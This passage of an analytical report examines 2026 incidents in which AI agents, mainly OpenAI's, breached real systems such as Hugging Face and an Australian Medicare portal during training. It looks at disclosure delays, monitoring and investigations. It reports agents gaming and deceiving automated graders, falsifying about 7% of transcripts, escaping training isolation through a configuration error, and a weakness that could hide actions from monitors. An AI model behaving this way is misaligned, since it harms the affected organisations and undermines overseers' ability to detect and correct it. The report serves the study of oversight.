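OpenAI and METR also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove the first goal but not the second.

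METR's report is only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how OpenAI responded or what fixes it planned, so the finding about rewards in training relies on OpenAI's own account. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text.

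On 28 July, about a month before it published this report, METR called for broader investigations that would also assess whether a developer's fixes address the root causes. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. At recent rates of progress, a developer might release a more capable model before then.

### From the Medicare breach to the email

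On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

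Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. OpenAI discovered it only because the attack on Hugging Face led the company to review old training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

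At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and it accepted that the breach might never have been discovered without its email. It now promises to notify those affected immediately, even if it has only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is extending its review of past runs back to November 2025 and will monitor new models more closely during training. The government set up a task force and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected system.

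Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but the first date is in universal time and the second is in Australian time. On a single clock the delay was 83 days. If time horizons double every four months, or about 122 days, that is

83 / 122 = 0.68 of a doubling,

during which the time horizon of the newest systems would grow by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.6.

OpenAI learned of the breach at most 54 days into the 83-day delay, then took at least 29 more days to send the email. Better detection could have shortened the first period. OpenAI could have avoided the second just by deciding to send the email as soon as it knew, which would have cut the whole delay to at most 54 days, or 0.44 of a doubling.

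### Other delays on the same scale

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest of these evaluations, depending on its date in April, though Anthropic may have known about the breaches sooner. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Meta also reported that a model had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

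| Interval | Length | Share of a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board, to the end of the research model's training | 60 days | 0.49 |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, to OpenAI telling Hugging Face | 9 days | 0.07 |
| Medicare breach, to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 0.68 |
| Anthropic's first breach, to its public disclosure | 91–120 days | 0.75–0.98 |

All of these intervals are shorter than one doubling time, so a fix ready at the end of any of them would have reached systems less than twice as capable, by this measure, as those that had failed.

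This measure is rough, however. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks and don't show how well a system can break into a computer or hide that it has done so. Progress also comes in steps, as new models are released. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra about a week before it wrote to Services Australia, so most of the progress in those 83 days may have come near the end. The doubling time is uncertain too. With METR's estimate of 89 days, the Medicare delay becomes 0.93 of a doubling.

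The table also mixes endpoints. Telling a victim lets it repair its own systems but doesn't correct the model. A developer can retrain a model without telling anyone, and OpenAI had stopped work on its research model six weeks before it emailed Australia. A model may also keep misbehaving long after its developer has published a full account.

### Pauses and a further escape

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The company's reasons, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might cross the highest cyber capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

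In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI promised stronger isolation and closer monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce while they work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment after learning what to look for, so a fairer test is whether the monitoring catches a new kind of failure.

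In one incident, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. California's attorney general describes the episode in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these claims.

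If they are correct, detection had improved greatly since the spring, but the response still lagged. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Two hours is a long time for agents that carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend in July, even though it is a tiny fraction of a doubling.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. People noticed this failure before release and acted on it, at a commercial cost.

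Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI fixed what they found and barred internet access during training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out more difficult routes.

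Outsiders found further problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

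In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material, according to Inc. Russia (2026). By then the release of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed any link to the incidents.

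### Faster repairs, weaker signals

AI systems may help shorten the repair stage. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were given. This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on known failures, as it did in Anthropic's earlier experiment with weak supervision. But somebody had already identified these failures, so we can learn little from this result about how quickly people would discover a new one. A mitigation may also stop working on a more capable model.

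Other evidence suggests that failures may become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and may then behave better than they do in use. OpenAI has also reported that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, and the company's plan to catch future incidents depends heavily on reading that reasoning.

The agents' attempts at deception during the attack on Hugging Face were unusually easy to investigate. OpenAI says the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. They worked on ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to check them for cheating, though METR believes it didn't. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot. More capable agents might write less about their plans to deceive and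 carry them out better.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is possible, but the escape in September came after the warning, and developers noticed it sooner than they had noticed the attack. So far, the signals have not disappeared, although evaluation awareness is rising and models' reasoning is becoming less readable.

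### The incidents nobody has counted

More old incidents came to light in the autumn. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

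California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew of, and neither number includes incidents OpenAI had missed.

Noisy failures are the likeliest to be found. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching any one misbehaving agent, independently of the others. With 700 agents, the chance of catching at least one is

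1 − 0.99^700 = 99.9%.

A single agent acting alone would escape notice 99% of the time, so a record of detected incidents will overrepresent large groups of clumsy agents relative to careful individual agents.

Developers could estimate how many incidents they miss by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team found 40 incidents, the other found 50, and 25 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. The teams would have found 65 different incidents between them and missed about 15. The method assumes that the teams overlook different things. If both used copies of the same model to read the records, they would probably overlook the same kinds of incidents, and the estimate would be too low.

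Much of the record also comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. They have the best information, but they also face lawsuits over what they report. OpenAI replied to California that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. A developer that expects to be singled out has a reason to search its old records less thoroughly. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which would weaken that incentive if regulators could also check for unreported incidents.

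The most recent escape in these accounts happened on 20 September. Several earlier incidents took two months or more to surface, so a lack of new reports by the end of November is only weak evidence that the new protections work.

None of these incidents involved a system known to be capable of irrecoverable harm. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, OpenAI rebuilt the systems its agents had taken over, and Services Australia could still investigate its portal three months after the breach. Each had time to recover from a slow response because the agents couldn't prevent the repairs.
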